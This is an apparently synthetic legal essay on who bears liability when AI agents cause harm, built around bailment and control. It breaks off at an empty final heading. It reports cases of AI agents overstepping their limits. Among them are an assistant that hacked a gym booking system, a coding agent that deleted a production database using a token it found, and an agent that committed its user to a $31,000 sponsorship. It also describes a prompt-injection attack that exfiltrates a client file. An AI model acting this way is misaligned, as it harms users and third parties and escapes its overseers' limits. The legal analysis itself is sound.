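# Who is responsible for a task given to an AI agent: bailment, agency and premises liability

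## Who is involved when a task is given to an AI agent, and why law looks at control

An AI agent is software, usually a language model with tools and memory, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set. Companies and individuals use AI agents to repair code, answer customers, buy goods and arrange travel. An agent is not a legal person and has no money, so when it does damage, the injured person must recover from somebody else or bear the loss. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet ruled on an AI agent's act as such, and no legal regime divides responsibility along the chain of companies that supply its parts. The closest American ruling is a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that logged in to Amazon customers' accounts, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the injunction has been appealed.

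The common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, has old rules for people who hold or direct something that can hurt others. Under bailment, a person who takes charge of another's goods must look after them. Agency law determines when one person's promises and wrongs count as another's. Under premises liability, whoever occupies land owes a duty to the people who enter it. All three base duties on control, so whether they fit an AI agent depends on who controls what while it works.

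### From instruction to result

When a chatbot drafts an email, the person who asked for it still decides whether to send it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts this with telling an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and buy the ticket with nobody watching. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, make the same distinction. A chatbot can write an itinerary, but an AI agent can also book it and check it against the traveller's other plans.

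In an AI agent, an ordinary program surrounds the language model. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes how the two interact. The program sends the model the user's request, the current state of the task and a list of available tools, such as a browser or a mailbox. The model returns text, some of which names a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step. The model keeps no memory between these calls. It only produces text, and the program carries out or blocks the actions that text proposes, such as opening the mailbox or paying the hotel. Burgess considers this important because whoever writes the program can make it block an action.

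How far an AI agent can go astray depends on the range of actions its tools allow and on its freedom to decide. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for businesses from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, treats the two separately. Tools that can only read a database are less dangerous than tools that can change it, and an AI agent that operates a whole computer can do nearly anything a person could do at the keyboard. The agent's freedom to decide depends on its instructions and on how often a person has to approve its actions. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every step. Further along, a person approves significant steps, such as payments, or only critical ones, such as deleting a database. At the far end, a person only reads the record afterwards. A point at which the AI agent must stop and obtain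 approval is called a confirmation step.

### Four roles

The user is the person or organisation that gives the AI agent a task. The deployer is the business that configures the AI agent and offers it to users, or runs it for its own purposes. The model provider trains the underlying model and usually runs it on its own servers. Anyone else the AI agent affects is a third party.

These roles are simplified. In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community listed seven kinds of participant, because it separated the firms that supply tools and building platforms from the firm that assembles the product. One company can fill several roles. The labels also differ between legal systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system for work is a "deployer", and only personal use is excluded.

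An incident in Melbourne in August 2026 shows the roles in practice. A gym member's AI assistant altered a booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to Australia's cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, names Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. The gym member was therefore the user, Anthropic was the model provider, and whoever had assembled the assistant was its deployer. The gym and the displaced customer were third parties.

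### Kinds of liability

The displaced customer had no agreement with the user, the deployer or Anthropic, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Users, deployers and model providers can divide losses among themselves in their terms of service, but a stranger to those terms has to rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement.

The usual basis for liability is negligence. A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone, and a person owes it only to particular people. IMDA's working group explains that Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two sides was close enough (lawyers call this proximity), and whether policy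 reasons count against a duty.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the person paying was not at fault. For example, an employer pays for the harm when its delivery driver runs a red light on the job. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. It can apply to the maker of a defective kettle, and the House of Lords imposed it in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) after water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine.

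Control matters in different ways in negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability. In negligence, what reasonable care required depends largely on what the person could have controlled. Some members of the Singapore group thought that control also bears on whether a duty exists, since those who decide where and how an AI agent runs ought to have its likely victims in mind. In vicarious liability, courts have traditionally looked at whether the hirer could direct how the worker did the job. Strict liability tends to fall on whoever introduced the hazard or put the product on the market.

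### What "control" can mean

The word covers several different positions, as the example of a car shows. A leasing company owns the car. An engineering firm leases it for three years and gives it to an employee for site visits. One evening the employee hands the keys to a hotel valet, who drives it down a ramp into the garage.

The leasing company owns the car throughout, though it may not know which city the car is in. Possession is factual control of a thing with the intention to exclude others from it. The engineering firm has possession while its employee drives, because she holds the car on the firm's behalf, and the hotel has possession once the valet takes the keys. Actual control is the practical ability to see, direct or stop what a thing or person does, and on the ramp only the valet has much actual control. The right to control is the legal entitlement to direct or stop something,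 whether or not anyone exercises it. The hotel may order its valet to slow down even if no manager is in the garage, and the engineering firm may ask for its car back. If the valet hits a pedestrian, knowing that the leasing company owns the car does little to show who could have prevented the collision.

With an AI agent, the four positions can be more widely separated. A user's documents may sit in her own account while a program on the deployer's server edits them, following text from a model on the provider's machines. The user, the deployer and the provider may each be entitled to stop some part of this, though possibly none of them is watching.

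### Why duties follow control

Putting a duty on somebody who can do nothing about the danger achieves little. Economists make the same point when they favor placing the duty on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply. Suppose one booking in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $9,000, an average of 90 cents a booking. If a travel firm can add an effective confirmation step for ten cents, while a customer could get the same protection only by watching the screen for twenty minutes, the firm should carry the duty. An analysis on the legal-policy site Lawfare applies this reasoning to the developers of AI agents, who choose the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the expense through their prices.

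*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of AI agents that act through people's online accounts, also places responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk, but reaches a different result by dividing it among three parties. The AI agent's supplier is responsible for actions outside the authorised scope, the website for careless basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding warnings. The think tank interface would leave most liability with the user while the AI agent does narrow, supervised tasks, and shift it to developers as the agent becomes more autonomous and the user's control shrinks, much as British law does for self-driving vehicles.

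The law also looks to the controller because whoever controls a thing usually understands it better than a bystander does. With AI agents, that knowledge is split along the chain. IMDA's working group observes that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's capabilities and safety but have limited insight into how it will be used. Firms further down the chain know the use but have less opportunity to change the model's behaviour.

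Another reason to hold a party responsible is that it benefits from the activity. A business that profits from an activity should not leave strangers to bear the resulting harm, and the Singapore group lists the distribution of benefits among the things to weigh when nobody foresaw the harm. But benefit is probably the weakest of the reasons for choosing between the parties, because everyone in the chain gains something. The travel firm earns its margin, the model provider earns its fee, and the user gets a free afternoon.

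Tying duties to control may also lead people to reduce their control, or appear to. The Singapore group worried that companies in control of an AI agent could disclaim liability because it had behaved unexpectedly, and that each company's disclaimer would pass the risk down until the user bore all of it. A rule based only on actual control would reward a company for not monitoring the agent. A rule based on the right to control would be harder to avoid this way, because a company can stop monitoring the agent and still have the right to control it.

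### The premise

All of these reasons depend on someone identifiable having enough control to carry the duty. English lawyers have made this assumption fairly openly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. An earlier draft, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treated AI in many cases as a tool of those who "exercise relevant control over it". As summarised in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the final statement's reasoning is that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. California has reached a similar position by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm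 autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the defendant can still contest causation, foreseeability and shares of fault.

A human or a company must answer for what an AI agent does, but this does not show that any of them controlled it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law has generally coped with AI as long as either the user controlled the output or the developer could foresee the uses and harms, and that AI agents weaken both control and foresight at once. Burgess thinks it would take luck to find a single culprit, because different owners may design and operate different parts of the system, and none of them directly determines its behaviour.

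The Singapore group used an invented case to examine the problem. Alice tells her AI assistant to ask before any high-impact step, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance. The assistant reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the service and exposes other customers' data. The group accepted that the incident could have occurred even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

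The UK statement is more confident, calling it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much then depends on how broadly a court defines the kind of act. Some in the Singapore group noted that negligence generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it was caused. A company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can certainly foresee financial loss. This argument partly answers the foreseeability problem, but it does not settle whether anyone could have stopped the theft, or whether several companies could each have stopped part of it while none had enough control to bear the duty alone.

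### A conference trip, in five versions

A travel firm sells a booking assistant, which it has built on another company's model. A consultant connects her mailbox, her files and her card to it and asks for a conference trip costing at most $1,500. She is the user, the travel firm is the deployer and the other company is the model provider. Her clients, the hotels and anyone who sells her a trip are third parties. What happens next differs:

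- **(a)** The assistant deletes a client folder.
- **(b)** The assistant keeps running after she thinks she has stopped it, and floods a hotel's booking system.
- **(c)** The assistant commits her to a $9,000 package.
- **(d)** The assistant posts a false accusation about a hotel.
- **(e)** The assistant reads hidden text on a web page and sends a client's file to a stranger, which costs the client $30,000.

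Version (e) is an example of prompt injection, in which a stranger gets an AI agent to follow instructions by placing them in material it reads. IMDA's framework for businesses warns of this risk and of AI agents overwhelming outside systems with requests, as in (b). As an example of (a), the working group's paper cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

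Yao describes cases that closely resemble the other two. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A month earlier, a software maintainer had reported that an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to people and blog, and did not review the post before it was published.

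## Bailment: files, accounts and passwords handed to an agent

When the consultant connects her files, mailbox and card to the booking assistant, she gives a company access to valuable things for a limited purpose. People have long handed over physical goods in the same way, under the law of bailment. In a bailment, one person, the bailor, hands a thing to another, the bailee, who must take care of it and return it or deal with it as agreed. Leaving a watch with a repairer creates one. The textbook chapter *Bailments and the Storage, Shipment, and Leasing of Goods* quotes a common definition, the rightful possession of goods by someone who does not own them. The property scholar Henry Smith points out in *Smith on Newman on Bailments* (2016) that a bailment doesn't require a contract, since someone who finds lost property becomes a bailee without one.

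If the travel firm were a bailee of the consultant's files, she would have several advantages over someone suing in ordinary negligence.

### How a bailment arises

A bailment starts with delivery, which means the owner gives up physical control of the thing or of whatever controls it, such as the key to a locked trunk. The recipient must also knowingly accept it. A cloakroom attendant who takes a coat usually does not become the bailee of a diamond necklace in its pocket, because nobody would expect one there.

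The recipient must also have possession, and many disputes over this requirement have involved car parks. A driver who hands the keys to an attendant generally makes the car park's operator a bailee, since the attendant can move the car and keep other people away from it. If the driver locks the car and keeps the keys, the driver has generally only rented a space.

The recipient must also be obliged to return the thing or deal with it as the owner directs. The thing may come back altered, as trousers do from a tailor. But if the recipient may keep it and hand over an equivalent, the arrangement is usually not a bailment. When a customer deposits banknotes, for example, the bank owns the money and owes her a debt.

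### What a bailee owes

A bailee must normally take ordinary care of the goods and give them back. American courts traditionally varied the standard according to who benefited. A neighbor who stored a piano as a favor owed little care, a warehouse that charged for storage owed ordinary care, and someone who borrowed the piano for free owed great care. Many courts now ask only whether the bailee took reasonable care in the circumstances.

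Bailment law helps an owner who does not know why her goods disappeared. In *Claflin v. Meyer* (1878), burglars had taken goods from a warehouse. New York's highest court said that an owner does not have to prove carelessness at first, only that she delivered the goods, asked for them back and did not get them. The warehouse must then explain the loss. If it shows that burglars took the goods, the owner must prove that the warehouse's carelessness let them in. English law favors owners more, because the bailee must prove that it took reasonable care or that its carelessness did not cause the loss.

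A rule like this would help the user of an AI agent, since the deployer usually has the record of which tools the agent ran and the user may not. Under the New York version, though, the deployer could probably meet its burden by pointing to prompt injection, which resembles a burglary. The user would then have to prove that the deployer's defenses were poor.

A bailee who uses goods in a way the owner did not permit loses the protection of the ordinary-care standard. In the classic example, someone hires a horse to ride to one town but rides to another, and must pay for the horse if it dies on the way, however carefully he rode. In *Bailment and the Property/Contract Interface*, Newman (2015) tries to explain this strict liability, which had puzzled other scholars. In Smith's summary of the argument, a contract can shape a bailment, but the bailment itself is only a transfer of possession,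 and property law supplies more of the background rules than people usually think. On that view, a hirer who exceeds the permission is in much the same position as a stranger who took the horse. Most American courts also hold a bailee strictly liable for delivering goods to the wrong person.

Under these rules, a deployer would be liable, even without proof of carelessness, if its AI agent received files for one purpose and did something else with them. A court would first have to decide how much latitude the user's instruction gave the agent.

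Bailees often pass goods on. In *Morris v CW Martin & Sons* (1966), a woman sent her mink stole to a furrier. With her agreement, the furrier sent it to a specialist cleaner, where an employee stole it. The English Court of Appeal let her sue the cleaner (a "sub-bailee"), although she had no contract with it, because it had knowingly taken charge of another person's goods for payment. An AI agent's deployer similarly passes the user's material to a model provider, and often to a cloud company. Sub-bailment would give the user a direct claim against each of them, subject to any terms the user had accepted.

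Companies can partly limit such claims by contract. D'Onfro (2022), in *The New Bailments*, argues that the parties to a bailment may adjust the duty of care but may not disclaim it entirely. She collected 58 cloud storage contracts and found that most disclaimed all liability for lost data. If cloud storage is a bailment, courts should refuse to enforce some of these terms and enforce others only after looking closely at the facts. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023), in *Data Property*, found similar clauses at Dropbox and Amazon Web Services, even though Dropbox's terms assure customers that "Your Stuff is yours". They would let courts uphold some disclaimers and reject others, depending on factors such as fairness, bargaining power and standard practice.

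### Whether anyone can possess data

Bailment developed for things that only one person can hold at a time, and American courts disagree about whether to extend this part of property law to data. Most of these cases concern conversion, the tort of interfering with someone's property so seriously that the wrongdoer must pay its full value.

Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased a computer system from Nationwide and used it for company business, personal email and customer records. When Nationwide ended his contract, it took back the equipment and cut off his access to its central computers, where his data was stored. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion. The court reasoned that a document on a hard drive has the same value as a paper one in a filing cabinet. Nationwide owned the machines and was entitled to take them back, so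 Thyroff's claim rested entirely on his interest in the data.

Other states are split on whether to allow conversion claims over electronic data. According to Grimmelmann and Mulligan, courts in Arkansas and Massachusetts have allowed them, courts in Tennessee and Georgia have refused them, and federal judges have declined to recognize them under Texas or Wisconsin law. Some bailment cases have involved data too, but only where the bailee also had the physical machine. In *Bridge Tower Dental v. Meridian Computer Center* (2012), for example, Idaho's highest court held a computer service company liable as a negligent bailee after it destroyed the data on a customer's hard drive.

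D'Onfro thinks the move from hard drives to cloud storage should make little difference. People who entrust their photographs or business records to someone else expect them to be kept reasonably safe, whether on paper or on a server. Courts have rarely considered the point, which she blames on arbitration clauses, the decline of litigation and the dominance of contracts rather than on any flaw in the idea.

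Grimmelmann and Mulligan define possessing data as controlling at least one copy of it. Under this definition, a cloud storage company is a bailee of its customers' data. It must take ordinary care of the data and let customers copy it out, but it need not store it forever. The definition gives nobody a right over the information itself, so a stranger who lawfully has another copy can do what he likes with it.

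Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), suggested that people might keep their rights in documents they entrust to internet companies, just as someone who hands a car to a valet or leaves a dog with a neighbor keeps her rights in it. The case concerned police who had obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for US states, has turned the idea into the *Common Law Privacy and Consumer Protection Act*, but ALEC says that recognizing a bailment would create no new obligations for service providers. Gorsuch's argument concerns what the government may search, so it offers only limited support for making a company pay when it loses a customer's files.

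Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, accepts that digital files could be objects of property rights even though they are intangible. He objects that nobody needs exclusive control of a file to use it, and that without exclusivity the logic of possession, bailment and conversion fails. A woman who lends her bicycle cannot ride it until it comes back, so the borrower's duty to return it matters. If she shares a file, she can go on using it, and getting the borrower's copy back would add nothing.

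This objection seems right for shared files but weaker for a sole copy. If a storage company has the only copy of a customer's records, she depends on it as much as she would on a warehouse, and she loses the records if the company deletes them. Grimmelmann and Mulligan's definition covers that loss well but does much less about leaks, because the owner of a copied file still possesses it. They would leave unauthorised copying to existing laws, such as those on trade secrets and computer misuse. In version (e), where the assistant sends a client's file to a stranger, the consultant and her client may therefore suffer serious harm without losing possession of anything.

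### England's preference for control

English courts have refused to extend possession to data. In *Your Response v Datateam Business Media* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database claimed a lien over it. A lien is a right to keep goods until their owner pays a bill, and the claim required possession. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court of Appeal held that a person can control electronic information but cannot possess it, though it admitted that a different answer would have had benefits.

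The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, later built on the idea of control. In 2023 it concluded that some digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, deserve property protection but are neither things that people can possess nor rights that they can enforce in court, the two traditional categories. According to Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), the Commission saw control as the closest equivalent to possession because both involve the power to exclude or admit others, but control doesn't require a physical object. The Commission chose not to define control by statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report On Control Of Digital Assets* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted judges to develop the concept flexibly, as they had developed possession.

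The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither traditional category. It does not specify which things qualify, so it leaves open whether an ordinary document file does.

In March 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* gave judges non-binding guidance on what control looks like in practice. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) lists the main forms. One person may control an asset directly through a private key, a secret code that authorises transfers. Several people may have to approve a transfer together, an automated program may determine when the asset moves, or a custodian may hold the keys for someone else. The concept of control suits AI agents better than possession does, because several parties can have different kinds of control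 at once.

But identifying who has control does not give the owner a bailor's remedies. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026), a man alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded him to learn the 24 words that would recreate his bitcoin wallet, and had then moved more than 2,300 bitcoin, worth at least £160 million. Mr Justice Cotter struck out his claim for conversion because the House of Lords had held in *OBG v Allan* that the tort covers only tangible goods. Other claims could continue, including those for restitution of the bitcoin.

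Restitution helps an owner recover an asset from whoever has it, or its value from whoever gained by taking it. It helps little when an AI agent deletes something, since nobody has the asset or has profited. The Law Commission had noticed a similar gap where someone "burns" a digital token, making it permanently unusable. It thought that courts could develop a new tort for such cases, borrowing parts of conversion, and Mr Justice Cotter left that possibility open. He also quoted a leading textbook's view that erasing data can be a trespass to the disk that stores it. That would help a user if the agent erased data on their own laptop, but someone else owns the disks that store a cloud account's data.

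### Version (a): the deleted client folder

In version (a), the booking assistant deletes one of the consultant's client folders. Whether the travel firm was ever a bailee depends on where the folder was.

If the file was in her own cloud drive and she had only given the assistant permission to open the drive, she had not delivered the file. She could still read, move and share everything in the drive, and the storage company held the disks the files were stored on. The travel firm resembles a visitor she let into her office. The storage company is a more plausible bailee, but it can argue that it followed an instruction from a program she had authorised.

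If the assistant had copied the folder to the travel firm's server and deleted only that copy, the firm might have been a bailee, but the consultant would have lost little or nothing. Bailment would help her most if she had uploaded her only copy to the firm. People who connect an AI agent to an existing account usually haven't done that.

The firm could also argue that it never accepted the client folder, because it needed only her travel dates and perhaps her passport details. The client work would then be like the necklace in the coat. This argument is weaker for the firm than for a cloakroom, because the firm designed the connection and could have asked for access to a single folder.

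She would most naturally complain that she asked for a conference trip and the assistant deleted a folder unrelated to it. A bailee who departed from instructions like this with her goods would be strictly liable. Without a bailment, her nearest claim is conversion, in a state that follows *Thyroff*. But the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines conversion as an intentional exercise of control over another's property. A removal man who burns the wrong box by mistake meets that definition, because he meant to burn that box. Nobody at the travel firm meant to do anything to this folder, and in law a program has no intention of its own. To treat the deletion as the firm's intentional act, a court would have to rely on the rules on acting through others.

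A negligence claim does not require proof of intention. The consultant could argue that a travel assistant never needed the power to delete files, or that the firm should have required confirmation before any deletion. Her contract may limit this claim, and many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

How much she can claim also depends on what she can restore. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would treat deleting one of several copies as trespass to chattels, a lesser wrong that would require her to show real harm, such as days without usable files. If she could open her backup at once, she would recover no damages under their approach.

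### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a first-hand account soon afterwards, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An AI agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do so, it looked for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave authority to delete data.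 In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

The most recent backup that Crane could then reach was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later got the data back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data. The television station 6abc cited both Crane and Railway as sources for the restoration in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

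Railway comes closest to being a bailee. It stored the data, had accepted it as part of a paid service and had to make it available to PocketOS. The rental businesses' records were in the same database, which would make PocketOS their bailee and Railway a sub-bailee. In a state whose courts would apply bailment to data, those businesses might have had a direct claim against Railway for the disruption that Saturday, even though they had no contract with it.

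They would still have had to answer the argument that Railway took ordinary care. Railway received a valid token and carried out the request, as it did for customers' automated scripts, and its documentation warned that deletion by this route was permanent. But customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In a thread about that loss on the company's support forum, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour period did not cover requests sent by programs.

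Railway had extended the delay to those requests by May 1, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A safeguard that the company already used elsewhere and could extend within about a week seems a small burden compared with the loss of a customer's database. American courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, so the delay that already existed on the website would probably be stronger evidence.

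PocketOS also contributed to the risk by leaving a powerful token in a file that the AI agent could read. Crane answers that Railway never warned him how powerful the token was, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious.

Bailment offers no obvious claim over the database against Cursor, which supplied the AI agent, or Anthropic, which supplied its model, because neither company ever held the database and PocketOS had not handed them the token. The doctrine therefore applies most easily to the company that stored the data.

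The rule about unexplained loss would have added little, since Railway could identify the request and the token used to make it. Crane also asked the AI agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed and had broken its instructions, which Crane calls a confession. But a language model writes such a reply after the event, so the reply is weaker evidence of the cause than the record of the program's actions.

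### Passwords and tokens

A password or token is valuable for the access it gives. A user who gives her password to an AI agent still knows it, so she has not given up possession of anything, and the deployer has nothing to return. She ends the arrangement by changing the password or cancelling the token.

A neighbor who takes a house key to water the plants is a bailee of the key, but not of the house, and should give the key back. The damage he can do does not depend on what the key cost. Sharing a password does not create even this limited bailment.

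According to the Taskforce's report, as DLA Piper explains it, a person does not control a bank account just by knowing its password. If an intruder deletes the record of a $5,000 deposit, the bank still owes the customer $5,000. By contrast, someone with the private key to a cryptocurrency can move the asset itself, much as someone holding a coin can carry it away.

Access to cloud files gives an AI agent a degree of control between access to a bank deposit and access to cryptocurrency. An agent with the password to a cloud drive may be able to destroy the only copy of a document, and the owner has no surviving debt to replace it, unlike the owner of a bank deposit. But the storage company can lock the account and may be able to restore the document, so the password gives less independent power than a cryptocurrency private key does.

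In the bitcoin case, by the husband's account, he lost the bitcoin even though he kept the physical wallet throughout and a PIN protected it, because anyone who knew the 24 words could recreate the wallet elsewhere. A user who gives such words to an AI agent gives it about as much control of a digital asset as she can, but she keeps the same control herself until somebody moves the asset.

A deployer that receives a password should keep it secret, use it only for the task, and delete it afterwards. These duties are closer to those of someone who has learned a secret than to those of someone looking after a parcel. English law already allows a claim for breach of confidence. DLA Piper counts it among the main claims still open to owners of digital assets, and the husband added it to his case.

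The PocketOS token raises a further difficulty because the user had never offered it to the AI agent. A user who lets an agent read her files has not necessarily agreed that it may use every password it finds there, just as a houseguest does not get permission to drive the car by finding its keys in a kitchen drawer.

### Spending power

The consultant's card lets the assistant spend, but no money passes to the travel firm until the assistant buys something. A card payment either instructs her bank to pay or borrows from the card's issuer. If she had given a human assistant $1,500 in a sealed envelope, to be returned unopened if he found no suitable trip, he would have been a bailee of the envelope, but a card number in a program's memory contains no money.

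She might instead pay $1,500 in advance into a travel account with the firm. The firm would usually owe her that amount as a debt, but would hold it on trust for her if the terms created a trust. If the firm became insolvent, a trust could protect the money from the firm's creditors.

In version (c), the assistant commits her to a $9,000 package. Whether she must honor the purchase depends on agency law rather than bailment, because nobody has lost or damaged anything she handed over.

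### Duties that do not need possession

The duty to return property is hard to apply to an AI agent's work, even when the deployer holds the user's only copy. The duty can still apply to altered property, as when a tailor shortens trousers, but the tailor and customer agree on the length beforehand. A user who tells an agent to tidy her files leaves it to decide what to merge, rename and discard, so no particular set of files is due back. The closest equivalent to return is being able to restore the files as they were before the task, which is possible only if someone kept the earlier version.

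Files can also be harder to recover when several companies share control of them. Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer, kept backups of his footage on the file-sharing site MegaUpload. In January 2012 the US authorities had its servers disconnected as part of a copyright prosecution, and around the same time his own hard drive failed. According to Grimmelmann and Mulligan, the government maintained that it had released the servers to Carpathia, which hosted them. Carpathia replied that it could not reach the files without MegaUpload's help, and MegaUpload could not pay for access while its assets were frozen. Each had some control over the footage, but Goodwin could not get it back for years.

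An AI agent can spread a user's data across several companies. The original may stay with a storage company while the deployer keeps a working copy and the model provider keeps a record of the text it processed. Each company may therefore have a separate copy, unlike in sub-bailment, where a single object passes from one holder to the next. The user wants the storage company to preserve her file but would probably prefer the model provider to delete its copy.

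Several of a bailee's duties still make sense for a company that has access without possession. The company can take reasonable care not to destroy what it can reach, which contract or negligence law may already require. It can stick to the purpose for which the user gave access and keep her information confidential. Instead of returning a thing, it can let her export her data, then delete its own copies and give up its access.

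The rules that favor owners most are harder to apply here, because courts developed them for people who had taken charge of someone else's goods. They include strict liability for going outside the permitted use, a direct claim against a sub-bailee, and the burden on the bailee to explain a loss. The burden of explanation, however, can be justified without possession, because a deployer usually has the record of what its AI agent did and the user often has no other way to find out. A court or legislature could therefore require the deployer to explain a deletion without first deciding whether anyone can possess a file.

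## Keeping or lending a risky thing: the agent itself as the object controlled

In bailment, the thing at risk belongs to the user. Other rules cover things that endanger other people, such as a car, a dog or a cylinder of gas, and make the person who lent, kept or had charge of the thing liable. If an AI agent counts as such a thing, a hotel it flooded or a company it hacked could claim against that person without a contract and, under some of these rules, without proving carelessness.

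### Lending a thing to the wrong person

A man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk may have to pay if the friend hits somebody. American lawyers call this negligent entrustment. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who supplies a movable thing can be liable for the resulting physical harm if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other reason.

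The relevant control is over the handover. The lender need not be in the car or able to stop it, because his fault was handing over the keys. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court extended the rule to a woman who had never owned the car. She had given her grandnephew the money to buy it, and there was evidence that she knew he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and drugs. Courts in some other states require the supplier to have had a right to control the thing when handing it over.

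The rule could fit a deployer that supplies a powerful AI agent to a customer who has announced a plan to attack hospital computers. It fits the booking assistant badly, because the consultant is a competent user and the danger comes from the assistant. Similarly, a firm that gives a sober driver a car with bad brakes may have to pay damages, but under other rules, such as product liability. Section 390 is also limited to physical harm, while AI agents have so far mostly caused lost data, disrupted business and the cost of investigations.

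The AI agent can also be compared to the unsafe borrower rather than to the thing lent. A deployer that gives an unreliable AI agent the power to delete files makes much the same mistake as the man who lent his car. Section 390 requires the recipient to be a person, so the victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, but the argument about what the deployer knew when it gave the agent that power would be similar.

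### Keeping an animal

A person who keeps an animal can be liable for harm it causes. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, illustrates the traditional American rule with a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If the pet were a Chihuahua, the neighbour would generally have to show that the farmer knew this particular dog was dangerous. Scherer suggests that courts might treat especially risky AI systems, such as autonomous weapons, like the wolf, and systems with a good safety record like the dog.

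England has a similar division in the Animals Act 1971. A species is dangerous if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of such an animal is liable for the damage it does, subject to a few defences. For any other animal, the victim must prove three things:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
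- That likelihood came from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or that are usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about those characteristics.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses at night. They broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The courts found that the keepers had not been careless in fencing the field. The House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses normally bolt when they panic and the keepers knew that.

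Under the Act, a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. An owner a hundred miles away is still a keeper, and if an animal escapes, its last keeper remains liable until someone else becomes its keeper. A person can therefore be a keeper without having actual control of the animal when it does the damage.

### Custody in French law

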